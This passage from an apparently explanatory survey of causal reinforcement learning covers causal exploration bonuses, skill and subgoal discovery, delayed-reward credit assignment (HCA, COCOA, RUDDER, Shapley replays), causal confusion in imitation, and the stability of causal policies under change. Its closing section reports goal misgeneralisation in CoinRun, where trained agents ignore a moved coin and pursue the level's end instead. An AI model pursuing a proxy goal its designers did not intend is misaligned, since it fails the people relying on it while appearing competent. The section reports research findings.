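ELDEN succeeded in the kitchen although it was poor at detecting influences there. Its best F1 score, which combines the share of true influences found with the share of reported influences that are real, was 0.25 out of 1. Such errors probably harm exploration less than recombination, because a falsely detected influence leads the robot to explore something uninteresting, whereas a false mask adds impossible transitions to the training data.

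Hu and colleagues acknowledge that curiosity about interactions may fail in tasks that need precise handling, such as turning the meatball to a particular angle, because the robot stops exploring an object once it has learned what affects it. ELDEN also doesn't distinguish the interactions that matter for the task from those that don't. If the corridor robot could reach the radio, it would explore the radio as much as the lock.

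### Skills defined by what they bring about

An ELDEN agent learns one policy for one task, whereas *SkiLD* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses interactions to build a set of reusable skills before the agent has a task. Earlier methods of this kind rewarded an agent for reaching many distinguishable states. An environment with many objects has far too many states to cover, and the agent tends to learn easy variations such as moving itself to different places.

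In SkiLD, a skill has two parts. One is a graph of the influences that should be active, for example from the robot to a hammer and from the hammer to a nail. The other is a number that distinguishes different ways of producing that graph, such as hammering the nail in different places. Two policies learn together:

1. A high-level policy selects a target graph. Its reward is $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has already seen that graph, so a graph seen 4 times earns 0.5 and one seen 10,000 times earns 0.01.
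2. A low-level policy chooses the actions. It earns a reward only when the influences in the current transition match the target graph exactly, plus an extra amount if an observer could tell from the resulting state which variant it was carrying out.

To decide which influences are active, SkiLD applies CDL's test to a single transition instead of an average.

With five objects and an action, a causal graph has 30 possible arrows, so there are about a billion possible graphs, most of which no robot could bring about. SkiLD therefore picks its targets only from graphs that have already occurred. Practising one of these often produces a new one by accident. For example, a robot that has learned to grasp a hammer will eventually hit something with it, which adds a new graph to the list. The robot rarely produces the exact target graph at first, so SkiLD also uses hindsight experience replay,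 with target graphs in place of goals.

When a task arrives, the skills stay fixed and a new policy learns only which one to use next. A task that takes hundreds of small movements may need just a few of these choices, which moves it back towards the top of the table of random attempts. On most of ten tasks in simulated households, Wang and colleagues report better results than other methods that practise without task rewards. The practice phase also uses environment steps, so it is worthwhile mainly when several tasks share the same skills.

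### Working towards a known goal

Neither ELDEN's bonus nor SkiLD's practice depends on the agent's final goal. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025) use that goal to decide what the agent should practise. In their introductory example, a craftsman in a game needs wood and stone to make a pickaxe, and only the pickaxe earns a reward.

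The method arranges subgoals in a causal graph. For the corridor robot, the subgoals could be to hold the key, hold the parcel, open the door and deliver the parcel. The robot needs the key to get the parcel and to open the door. Delivery is an AND subgoal because it requires both holding the parcel and opening the door. Opening the door would be an OR subgoal if either a key or a code could open it.

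The agent knows the list of subgoals but not the arrows. It proceeds as follows:

1. It learns to achieve the subgoals that have no prerequisites, such as picking up the key.
2. It selects one subgoal it has mastered and adds it to a set for experiments.
3. Over many episodes, it achieves the subgoals in this set in random order, acts at random after each, and records which other subgoals it then happens to achieve.
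4. It estimates the arrows from these records and looks for new subgoals whose prerequisites are all in the set.
5. It practises those subgoals, then returns to step 2 until it has mastered the final goal.

Achieving a subgoal counts as an intervention because the agent does so deliberately and the subgoal is assumed to stay achieved. The craftsman who starts with only a stone will probably never make a pickaxe, so the records show no causal arrow from stone to pickaxe. When he starts with both stone and wood, random actions sometimes produce a pickaxe.

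An agent that selects subgoals at random in step 2 may spend a long time on ones that don't help it reach the final goal. Khorasani and colleagues propose picking the subgoal with the largest estimated causal effect on that goal, which works best when all the subgoals are AND subgoals. For OR subgoals, where one route is enough, they propose a rule modelled on route planning. It adds the effort of reaching a subgoal to the estimated effort of getting from there to the final goal, and picks the subgoal with the lowest total.

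They measure cost as the expected number of environment steps spent on experiments and practice. Ignoring constant factors, the bounds for $n$ subgoals are:

| Subgoal graph | Targeted selection, at most | Random selection, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Tree in which each subgoal leads to $b$ others | $b \log^2 n$ | $b\,n^2$ |
| Random graph with density $c$ | $n^{4/3 + 2c/3} \log n$ | $n^2$ |

In a tree with three branches at each point, 1,093 subgoals fit into seven levels, so the agent never needs more than seven of them to reach a goal. An agent that selects subgoals at random will also try a large share of the rest. The terms $\log^2 n$ and $n^2$ are squared because each new subgoal makes later experiments longer, since the agent has to achieve every subgoal in its set again in each episode. For 100 subgoals, $\log^2 n$ is about 21 and $n^2$ is 10,000.

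The benefit is much smaller in random graphs where each possible link exists with probability $c \log n/(n-1)$, with $c$ between 0 and 1. With 100 subgoals and $c = 0.1$, the targeted bound is about 2,900, compared with 10,000 for random selection. At $c = 0.5$, the targeted bound is about 9,900, and the guaranteed advantage disappears as $c$ approaches 1. When most subgoals are connected to the goal, directly or indirectly, leaving some out helps little.

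These proofs assume that the agent finds the arrows without error, that it can learn any subgoal whose prerequisites it has, and that each further subgoal takes the same number of steps. They also assume that the estimated effect of a subgoal that leads to the goal is never zero. This last condition is hard to meet early in training, when the agent has never reached the goal and has no direct evidence of what leads there.

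In simulations with artificial graphs, targeted selection was more efficient than random selection, especially when the graphs were sparse. The more realistic test used the two-dimensional Minecraft, with a reward only for the final item. There, all versions of the method learned faster than five earlier methods, including hindsight experience replay and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that uses no subgoals. Even the version with random selection outperformed them, so part of the improvement comes from the graph rather than the targeting.

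The agent's graph of the Minecraft subgoals lacked 6.0 true arrows on average and contained 6.3 false ones. An older discovery method missed only 4.2 true arrows but added 15.6 false ones, and agents that used it learned more slowly. A false arrow in a subgoal graph makes the agent master a prerequisite it doesn't need before it may attempt the next item, which can waste many episodes. In the dynamics models discussed earlier, by contrast, an extra arrow usually did less harm than a missing one.

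Khorasani and colleagues also prove that some arrows cannot be found. Suppose a delivery required the robot to hold both the key and the parcel. The robot can never hold the parcel without already having the key, so it could never observe what happens when only the key is missing. Failing to find this arrow does no harm, because an agent that fetches the parcel will have the key anyway.

### Finding subgoals at crossroads

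Somebody has to supply the list of subgoals for this method. In Minecraft the items in a player's inventory are obvious candidates, but a maze has no such list. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Discovery with Causal Capacity for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, look for subgoals in places where an agent has many possible futures. They define the causal capacity of a state as the entropy, or uncertainty, of the next state when the agent acts at random:

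$$C(s) = H(S' \mid S = s).$$

The capacity is 2 bits at a crossing with four equally likely exits and 1 bit in a passage that leads only forwards or back. The method collects data with a random policy, groups similar next states, and estimates the capacity of each place from how often each group occurs. It then selects places with a capacity above a threshold as subgoals. If random movement does not cover the whole maze, the agent first learns to reach the latest subgoal and then explores at random from there. Another network learns to predict the next subgoal from any position.

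Capacity is closely related to causal action influence, but it also counts noise:

$$H(S' \mid s) = I(S'; A \mid s) + H(S' \mid A, s).$$

The first term on the right is influence, here on the whole state instead of one object, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. For the lock in the corridor, the entropy is 0.61 bits, of which 0.37 are influence and 0.24 come from the lock's random sticking. A light that flickered at random would have an entropy of 1 bit even if the robot had no influence on it. Yu and colleagues therefore describe capacity as an upper limit on the influence an action can have. Seitzer and colleagues had tested the same entropy, for a single object, as a detector of influence. Its average precision in the pick-and-place task was 0.73, compared with 0.96 for their own measure.

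Noise hardly matters in a maze, because a step to the left reliably moves the agent left. Yu and colleagues tested their method in two simulated mazes and two simulated houses. Starting points and destinations were random, and the agent received a reward only on arrival. The crossings and doorways the method selected as subgoals looked sensible. With the learning algorithm TD3, it achieved a success rate at least 25% higher on average than the alternatives, including causal action influence. The full training took about five hours, compared with two for TD3 alone, although finding the subgoals and training the predictor took less than 3% of the computing time.

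The setup of the comparison somewhat favours the new method. Its agents also received an extra reward for progress towards the predicted subgoal, and they performed worse without it. Causal action influence was designed for robots that handle objects, but a maze has no objects to handle.

### Pretrained models as guides

Vision-language-action models are large neural networks, trained on many recordings of robots at work, that turn a camera image and a written instruction into a movement. They already contain much of what a causal bonus helps an agent discover, without an explicit graph. A robot that uses such a model may not have to discover for itself that a gripper can move a cube.

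Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, use a vision-language-action model as a temporary teacher. Their method, VLAJS, trains a robot arm with PPO and queries the teacher for a suggested movement on at most 20% of steps. It adds a penalty of one minus the cosine of the angle between the suggested movement and the robot's own. The penalty is 0 if the two point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposed. It does not depend on the length of the movement, so the robot can learn how far and how fast to move. As rewards improve, the method queries the teacher less often, and then stops permanently.

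The researchers tested VLAJS and PPO alone on nine versions of standard simulated tasks, with the rewards made sparser or less helpful. They compared success rates after a fixed number of steps, over six runs. VLAJS averaged 78.1% and PPO alone 34.2%. In one version of lifting a cube, VLAJS reached 95.1% after 9.9 million steps, while PPO alone stayed at 0%. In several tasks, VLAJS needed less than half as many steps as PPO alone. But in the hardest version of picking and placing a cube, VLAJS averaged 65.9% with a confidence interval from 0% to 100%, and in two of the easier versions PPO alone did slightly better.

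Imitating the teacher's movements exactly averaged only 35.3% success, hardly more than PPO. The teacher succeeds about 40% of the time, so a robot that copies it closely also copies its mistakes. On a real arm, the policies trained with VLAJS lifted a cube in 70% of 20 trials and placed it correctly in 80%, while the teacher managed 47% and 40%.

It is less clear how good the teacher must be. Moroncelli and colleagues found that teachers with a success rate of only 10% still sped up learning, and concluded that the teacher's own performance is not critical. But they also tested a simpler method, which kept the teacher throughout training, on four tasks stretched to ten times their usual length. On these longer tasks, PPO alone never succeeded within the allotted steps, while the weak teacher raised the success rate to 8.3% and the better one raised it to 40.3%. A good teacher seems to matter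 most on long tasks, where random exploration is least likely to succeed.

These results weaken the case for causal exploration in settings covered by a model's pretraining, such as moving cubes around a table. They don't show which approach is better, because Moroncelli and colleagues compared VLAJS only with PPO and with closer imitation of the teacher. The methods could also be combined, using the teacher to guide the arm to the cube and a measure of causal influence to select which moments to replay. A causal method has a clearer advantage where the teacher's training included nothing relevant, as in the corridor example, where an imagined wiring fault jams the lock whenever the radio plays.

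The two approaches also require different kinds of human work. A vision-language-action model learns from large collections of demonstrations and, as Moroncelli and colleagues note, often needs expensive further training for each new environment. Causal action influence and ELDEN need no demonstrations, but somebody has to divide the world into objects and, for a subgoal graph, also list the subgoals. In all of these experiments a program recognised success, so the savings are in environment steps, not human judgements.

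## Assigning a delayed reward to the actions that caused it

Once the corridor robot has made its first delivery, it has to work out which of its actions led to the delivery. Suppose it took the key and the parcel, paced up and down the corridor, and delivered the parcel 50 steps after taking the key. With a discount factor of 0.9, the delivery adds 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, to the return from taking the key, but about 0.35 to the return from a pointless turn ten steps before the end. Discounting treats actions closer to the reward as more relevant, which works badly when an early action matters most.

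With a discount factor of 1, the key would get as much credit as the pointless turn, but no more. The difference still emerges over many attempts, because the robot also makes pointless turns when it fails, but never succeeds without the key. The problem is the number of attempts required. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* that the simplest value-learning methods, which update each state's value from that of the next state, move a final reward back by only one step per episode. In a 100-step task, the first action gets no credit until about the hundredth success.

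Luck also adds noise. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an agent receives 100 points if a coin lands heads, plus 1 point if it chooses the better of two actions. The coin gives the return a standard deviation of 50 points, so the agent has to try each action about 20,000 times to estimate the one-point difference with a standard error of half a point. If it could compare both actions under the same coin toss, one comparison would be enough. Rewards unrelated to the action add noise in the same way.

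Most algorithms reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline, the return they expect from the current state, from the actual return. They reinforce an action only if the difference is positive. An ordinary baseline cannot remove the noise from the coin, because the agent doesn't know in advance how it will land.

### Hindsight credit assignment

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, use information that arrives after the action. Their method, HCA, looks back from a later state $s'$ and estimates how probable each earlier action $a$ was, given that the agent ended up there. It compares this hindsight probability $h$ with the policy's ordinary probability of the action:

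$$w(a) = \frac{h(a \mid s, s')}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1.$$

The reward received in $s'$ counts towards the action in proportion to this weight. If the robot chooses an action 20% of the time, but chose it in 60% of the attempts that reached $s'$, the weight is 2. If the action made no difference to reaching $s'$, the two probabilities are equal and the weight is zero, however recent the action was.

The formula also gives a weight to actions the robot did not take. After a delivery, HCA can raise the value of taking the key and lower the value of leaving it on the shelf. Another version of HCA computes the weights from the total return instead of a later state. This version is easier to learn because the return is a single number.

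A network learns the hindsight probabilities by predicting the action from pairs of earlier and later states. But these probabilities depend on the policy, which changes as the agent learns. Suppose the robot starts to choose a useless action 50% of the time instead of 20%, while the network still predicts 20%. The weight is then 0.2/0.5 − 1 = −0.6, so HCA penalises an action that did no harm.

*Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (Schubert, 2022) found that this lag was HCA's main weakness. HCA clearly beat time-based credit on all of Schubert's tasks when given perfect hindsight probabilities, but the learned probabilities often could not keep up with the policy. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov et al., 2021) addresses this by building the current policy into the estimate of those probabilities, which helped in Schubert's tests.

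Schubert also gave HCA a known causal graph, so it could ignore variables that don't affect the outcome. For the corridor robot, this would reduce the number of possible pairs of earlier and later states from about a million (1,024²) to 1,024 (32²). HCA with the graph always learned better than the original HCA, and on several tasks it beat time-based credit. Like the researchers who tested CBM, Schubert had added the irrelevant variables himself.

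### Counterfactual credit assignment

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber et al., 2020) uses later information to improve the baseline. In its example, Alice plays football badly with strangers, but her team wins because her partner Megan is very good. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and Alice's baseline is her expectation of 0 before the game, the win reinforces all her actions by 1, including her mistakes. By the end of the game, she knows how good Megan is. If teams with Megan win 95% of their games, the right baseline is 0.9, and the win reinforces Alice's actions by only 0.1.

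The later information must not depend on Alice's own action. If the baseline used the final result, it would equal the return in every game, and she would learn nothing. Mesnard and colleagues prove that the method, CCA, is still correct on average if the information is independent of the action, given what the agent knew at the time. CCA's baseline also predicts the return at least as well as an ordinary one.

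A designer can sometimes supply this information, such as an opponent's hidden observations in a computer game. Otherwise, a network can learn a summary of later events that helps to predict the return but contains no information about the action. The corridor's sticking lock is difficult because the robot finds out whether the lock was free only if it chooses *unlock*, so the raw observation reveals the action. Mesnard and colleagues also describe a version that infers the underlying chance event with a learned model, but its guarantee holds only if that model is accurate.

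### COCOA

COCOA, which Meulemans, Schug and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks back from the reward itself or from a learned description of the rewarding event. As Li and colleagues write it, the coefficient for an action is

$$w(a) = \frac{P(\text{outcome} \mid s,a)}{P(\text{outcome} \mid s)} - 1.$$

Suppose the robot takes the key in 20% of its attempts and delivers the parcel in 90% of those, since it can try the lock more than once. It never succeeds without the key, so its overall success rate is 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%. Taking the key scores 0.9/0.18 − 1 = 4, and leaving it scores 0/0.18 − 1 = −1.

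Each delivery earns a reward of 1 and occurs in 18% of attempts, so taking the key gets an average credit of 0.18 × 4 = 0.72 and leaving it gets −0.18. These credits equal the success rate after each choice, 90% or 0%, minus the overall rate of 18%. The coefficient for taking the key shrinks as the robot improves. Once the robot takes the key in 90% of attempts, its overall success rate is 81% and the coefficient is only 0.11.

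By Bayes' rule, COCOA's coefficient equals HCA's weight when both are computed from the same outcome. The choice of outcome matters because a state can contain a trace of an irrelevant action. Suppose every attempt ends with a bonus of 0.5, whatever the robot did. The final state still shows whether the robot has the key. Working back from that state, HCA gives taking the key a weight of 4 in the 20% of attempts where the robot took it, and −1 in the rest. These weights average zero, but they add noise in every attempt. COCOA works back from the bonus itself, which is equally likely with or without the key, so the coefficient is always zero. If the bonus were 1, the same as the reward for a delivery, COCOA would need a description of the event to tell the two apart.

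### Moving the reward to an earlier step

Another approach changes when the reward arrives without changing the learning algorithm. RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a network to predict the final return from the episode so far. It then replaces the delayed reward with a reward at each step equal to the change in this prediction.

For the robot above, the prediction starts at 0.18 and rises to 0.90 when the robot takes the key, so that step earns 0.72 immediately. The remaining 0.10 arrives when the lock turns. If the lock never turns, the prediction falls to 0 and the robot loses 0.90 at the door, although it chose the same actions. RUDDER therefore rewards taking the key early, but it still credits or blames actions for chance events that happen at the same moment. It also depends on how well the network predicts. A network that learned to associate the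 corridor light with deliveries would reward the robot whenever the light came on.

Later methods add causal structure to reward redistribution. *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) treats the missing step rewards as hidden quantities that add up to the observed return. Its model learns which state variables and which parts of the action produce each hidden reward. But only the totals constrain these estimates, so if an irrelevant light was on during every delivery, a model that includes the light as a cause of reward could fit just as well.

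*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (VCBM; Selvakumar, 2026) replaces the learned prediction with a statistical test. VCBM compares how often each state variable changes after each action. It treats a variable as controlled if this rate depends on the action, and as noise if the variable changes at random regardless of the action. It then "bookmarks" the states where an action can change a controlled variable, and records the average final return for each action there. Because it ignores the noise variables, it can pool episodes that differ only in those variables.

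Selvakumar tested VCBM on a task with one decision. The agent sees a watch from one of four brands and decides whether to repair it, and the sale price arrives 50 steps later. Over 20 runs, VCBM needed 1,532 episodes on average to make the right decision 95% of the time, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER. VCBM identified the role of every variable correctly in all 20 runs.

The comparison is weaker evidence about larger problems. VCBM tries both actions at least 60 times for each brand, which takes about 480 episodes, and the success measure averages over 750 episodes. These two settings probably explain why 19 of the 20 runs finished within 25 episodes of each other, at about 1,200. The task also suits the method unusually well, because only the first action has any effect. In a longer task, the average return at one bookmark would still include the effects of all later decisions.

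### Replaying an episode with some actions changed

Li and colleagues argue that HCA, CCA and COCOA are not counterfactual in the strict sense, because they condition only on what happened later. Their method replays the episode in a simulator with some actions replaced, and keeps the recorded chance events wherever the replay still matches the original.

When several actions were necessary for a reward, replacing each one separately gives them too much credit in total. Suppose a delivery earned a reward of 1 and required picking up both the key and the parcel. Replacing either action alone lowers the return by 1, so the two actions receive a total credit of 2. The method therefore uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that makes the replacements one after another in every possible order and averages the extra loss each one causes. In either order, the first replacement lowers the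 return by 1 and the second lowers it no further, so each action gets a credit of 0.5.

Li and colleagues judge methods by five properties:

- **Admissibility:** an action with no effect on the outcome gets no credit.
- **Power:** an action that affected the outcome gets some credit.
- **Normality:** if two actions have equal effects, the one whose alternative was more likely gets more credit. Taking the key earns more if the robot usually leaves it.
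- **Effect scaling:** with the same alternatives, a larger effect earns more credit.
- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to the difference between the actual return and the return with every action replaced.

They assessed each method on a noisy 100-step problem in which only the first action matters:

| Method | Admissibility | Power | Normality | Effect scaling | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
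| Discounted reward | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| RUDDER | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| HCA | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| CCA | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| COCOA | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Counterfactual Shapley | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These results depend partly on the chosen problem. COCOA fails on power on that problem, but it gave the key plenty of credit in the corridor. The properties also come from the same research group's earlier work on Shapley values, so it is unsurprising that the group's method does best.

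The proof that the method always satisfies power is also incomplete, because it does not account for positive and negative contributions cancelling. Suppose a door opens if two switches match. Both switches are up, and the replacement for each action would put its switch down. Changing either switch alone closes the door, but changing both leaves it open. Each switch therefore contributes 1 in one order and −1 in the other, so both get zero credit. This cancellation requires an unfavourable choice of replacements. Li and colleagues draw replacements from the agent's own policy during training, which in this example would give both switches some credit unless the policy had no randomness.

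The credit an action gets always depends on the replacement actions it is compared with. In a small maze with a key and a door, Li and colleagues found that all 13 steps of the best route got similar credit when the replacements were random. When the replacements came from a policy that already headed for the goal but ignored walls, the steps after the door got almost no credit.

The credit an action receives also depends on how the method models chance. In the earlier question about yesterday's robot, the lock was free, so fetching the parcel would have led to success. Li and colleagues instead assume that chance events are independent in different states. A robot that holds the parcel is in a different state, so their method would sample the lock's behaviour again, with a 60% chance of success. As with Kim and colleagues' counterfactual world model, this choice doesn't bias learning on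 average, but it changes the credit in a particular episode.

In the noisy problem behind the table, the new method combined with PPO found the right action in all 1,000 runs. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, succeeded in about 58% of runs, and PPO alone in about 5%. The new method needed a quarter as many episodes as PPO, but each episode required a second, simulated run, so the number of steps fell only by half. In another test, the agent chose between a branch that rewarded skill and one that rewarded luck. Without noise, several older methods did at least as well as the new one. With moderate noise, the new method beat all ten alternatives.

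Long chains of necessary actions were harder. The agent had to make up to 25 correct choices in a row, and every run began with one successful example. The other methods failed on chains of 15 or more steps. The Shapley method continued to learn, but less reliably as the chain grew. It used 16 replays per episode, so it needed fewer episodes but not fewer total steps. All these problems are tiny, and the method needs a simulator that it can reset, which rules out most physical robots.

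### A language model names the causes

A language model may recognise the cause of a reward without any replay. In *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026), Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee give a completed episode to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which lists the earlier events that explain each outcome and how much each contributed. Their method, an explanatory world model, moves the reward to those events. It can then trace those events to their own causes and move the reward back again, without changing the total reward.

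The method was tested on Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools, with all rewards held back until the end of the episode. In one episode worth 4 points, the first round of redistribution moved the points to collecting wood, making a sword and collecting stone. The next round moved some of them to placing a table and making a pickaxe, which had made the later achievements possible.

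PPO trained on only the final reward did barely better than random play. The new explanatory method learned at every episode length, and at 1,000 steps it scored about twice as much as LaRe, an earlier method that uses a language model to construct reward features. In WordCraft, a game about combining ingredients, all the methods solved the easy version. In the harder version, the explanatory method came close to a variant that was given the true recipes, while PPO did little better than chance.

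These games follow familiar rules, so the language model could supply knowledge that the agent would otherwise have to discover. The comparison with true recipes is useful, but it measures the agent's score, not whether each named cause was correct. Corcoll and colleagues also tried the method on recommendations at a streaming service. Their system was almost four times as likely as an ordinary fine-tuned model to reproduce past recommendations that users had followed up. However, the language model's own explanations defined the reward in training. The test also replayed old logs, so it did not show how users would respond to the new recommendations.

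### Credit for language-model agents

Training language models also requires credit assignment. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), an agent that browses the web or writes software may take more than 100 turns and produce hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) before it receives feedback on whether it succeeded. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, compares each attempt's final reward with the average for several attempts at the same task. It then gives every token in an attempt the same credit, so a wrong command at the third turn gets the same credit as the correct work that follows.

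Several methods from 2026 apply counterfactual credit to this problem. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) trains teams of language models by comparing the team's result with its result without one member. When a "thinker" advises a "solver", the solver also attempts the task alone. The thinker's credit is 1 if the pair succeeds and the solver alone fails, 0 if both attempts succeed, and −1 if the pair fails and the solver alone succeeds. The solver's separate attempt does not depend on the advice, so it is a valid baseline.

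Assigning credit by removing one member at a time can miss overlapping contributions. If two reviewers would each have caught the same error, the team still succeeds when either one is removed, so both get zero credit. Shapley values would divide the credit between them, but computing these values requires results for more combinations of members.

*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) is a counterpart to RUDDER for single models. It divides a model's written reasoning into segments and measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer after each one. A segment that raises this probability from 10% to 60% gets much of the credit. The method also measures progress towards a reference solution, and it doesn't require generating additional text. It may undervalue valid reasoning that takes a different route, and Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that the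 estimates could become meaningless when a problem has several very different solutions.

Selvakumar adapted VCBM to language-model agents that use everyday apps in AppWorld, a simulated environment. The statistical test for controlled variables does not work on free text, so this version bookmarks every command that changes something. It gives more credit to the bookmarks whose output most resembles the agent's final observation. In the last round of training, the agent succeeded in 22 of 48 attempts, compared with 17 for the same algorithm with uniform credit. Selvakumar trained each version only once, so five extra successes are weak evidence of an improvement.

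### Checking a guess against real reruns

A language model can predict from a transcript what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, but the prediction can be wrong even about whether an action helped or harmed. Zhang proves that transcripts alone may not be enough to determine this.

Suppose an agent sends each file through server *A* or server *B*, using each half the time. A hidden signal, which the transcript omits, determines its choice, and every file arrives. This could happen because *A* always works and *B* works only when the signal selects it, or the reverse. Always choosing *A* would succeed 50 percentage points more often than always choosing *B* in the first case, and 50 points less often in the second. Both cases produce identical transcripts, so a reader could not tell which server is better even from an unlimited number of them. The corridor robot's human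 operators created the same problem when they felt through the joystick whether the lock was free.

To test whether a decision affected the outcome, an experimenter can restore the situation just before it, let the agent continue once with each action, and repeat this many times. Zhang shows that the average difference in outcome measures the decision's causal effect, provided that both branches follow the same rules afterwards. This effect is specific to the alternative action tested and to how the agent behaved after the decision. For example, a better agent might recover from a mistake that made this one fail.

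Feeding the earlier conversation back into the model doesn't fully recreate the original run. It doesn't restore a file the agent has deleted, for example, and the model's internal calculations may differ slightly even when the text is the same. Zhang therefore recommends repeating supposedly identical reruns to measure how much the results vary on their own.

A language model's guesses can still be useful for training if they are right often enough. Developers can check this by rerunning a sample of decisions and comparing the measured effects with the guesses. Rerunning every decision would take a lot of compute. Ten reruns from each turn of a 64-turn attempt would add 640 partial runs, equivalent to about 320 full attempts because the average rerun starts halfway through.

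Reruns can also increase the need for human feedback, because each one produces a new result to judge. If people rated every outcome in the noisy 100-step problem, the Shapley method would need a quarter as many episodes as PPO but half as many ratings, since each episode includes a replay. RUDDER and explanatory world models only reassign a reward that somebody has already given, so they need no additional ratings. If they help the agent learn from fewer rated attempts, they reduce both the ratings and the environment steps needed.

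## Whether causal structure keeps agents reliable when the environment changes

An agent that has learned its task from little feedback in one setting may fail in the next. Suppose the operators logged deliveries in half of the hours when the corridor light was on and in none when it was off. The light was on for the eight working hours of each day, but the owners then decide to leave it on day and night. Deliveries now happen in only a sixth of the hours with the light on, so a forecast based on the light is three times too high. A robot at the door with the key can still turn the lock 60% of the time, because nobody has changed the lock.

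The invariance argument for causal models is that the mechanism linking an effect to its direct causes can stay fixed while the correlations around it change, so a policy that relies only on the causes should keep working. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car trained in sunny California that learns to associate a blue sky with safety. They also built a version of PPO that ignores spurious features by construction. In variants of the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the method removed at least 99.8% of the performance gap. CDL's stable predictions at unseen positions also fit the argument.

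The argument fails if the mechanism changes. A stiffer lock would make the 60% estimate wrong, and a keypad would also make the causal graph wrong. The agent must also observe all the causes that vary. If damp air makes the lock stick and the robot cannot measure humidity, its 60% estimate is an average over one building's weather. The sensors must also keep working as before. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that a change in measurement can alter the policy an imitator learns, even if the expert makes decisions as before.

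### Imitators that do worse with more information

Behavioural cloning trains a network to predict an expert's action from what the expert observed. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images that include a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the expert's actions very well but is useless on the road, because the light comes on only in response to braking. A network trained on images without the dashboard has to base its braking on pedestrians instead.

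Imitators can make this mistake whenever the input reveals the previous action. Suppose a driver brakes five times in 1,000 video frames, for many frames each time. The rule "repeat the last action" is wrong only in the ten frames where braking starts or stops, so it is 99% accurate, but a car that follows it never starts to brake.

De Haan and colleagues tested this on two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the previous action to the input, which in the games meant printing it on the screen as a number. The imitators predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly with or without the previous action. When they acted for themselves, those that saw it needed many more demonstrations to match those that didn't, or never matched them. In Pong, the imitators that saw the previous action predicted the expert's actions better but scored lower. De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier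 driving experiment in a realistic video game. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one that did not, but it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

Statistical tests on the demonstrations could not identify the causes. In one control task, the previous state and action fully determine the present state, so no variable adds information once those two are known. The irrelevant variable scored 0.027 bits, higher than the two true causes, which scored 0.013 and 0.019.

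De Haan and colleagues propose solving this by experiment. They train one network with randomly chosen inputs hidden, so that it learns a policy for every possible set of causes. They then run some of these policies for an episode each and estimate how much making each input visible raises or lowers the total reward. After tens of episodes, this method performed nearly as well as an imitator without the misleading input. On one task, GAIL, an imitation method that also practises in the environment, needed about 1,500 episodes.

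Another version asks the expert what to do in the states where the candidate policies disagree most. It reduces the number of expert answers needed as well as environment steps, which is rare in this literature. DAgger, the standard method of querying an expert, needed hundreds of answers on one control task and tens of thousands on another to match an imitator without the misleading input. The targeted version closed part of that performance gap with far fewer answers. However, the expert was a trained program that supplied the correct action, which is more informative than a preference between two recordings. The queries also did not help on the Atari games.

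Later findings conflict on whether GAIL avoids the problem. De Haan and colleagues found that the extra input made no significant difference to GAIL's performance, while *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) reports that GAIL failed in similar tests. The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) needs neither expert answers nor rewards. It varies the starting state to find misleading inputs, and the paper proves that under certain assumptions the method never hides a true cause. It was tested on two simple control tasks.

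### The coin at the end of the level

An agent that learns from its own rewards can make a similar mistake about its goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

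A later paper, also called *CoinRun* (2023), measured how little the coin affected an agent's behavior. An agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, while a program that only cycled through rightward moves and jumps collected it in 55.5%.

PPO trains two networks, one that chooses actions and one that estimates their value. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different wrong goals. The value network gave its highest estimates near the end wall, and a coin made no visible difference. But when the researchers made that wall permeable, the action network took the agent through it and kept going right in all 114 cases.

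The reward function was correct, but reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward in every training level. More levels of the same kind could not have shown the agent which of the two the reward was for. An agent that explicitly searched for the causes of its reward would have had the same difficulty unless someone told it that the coin mattered or moved the coin away from the end.

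### Habits that create their own correlations

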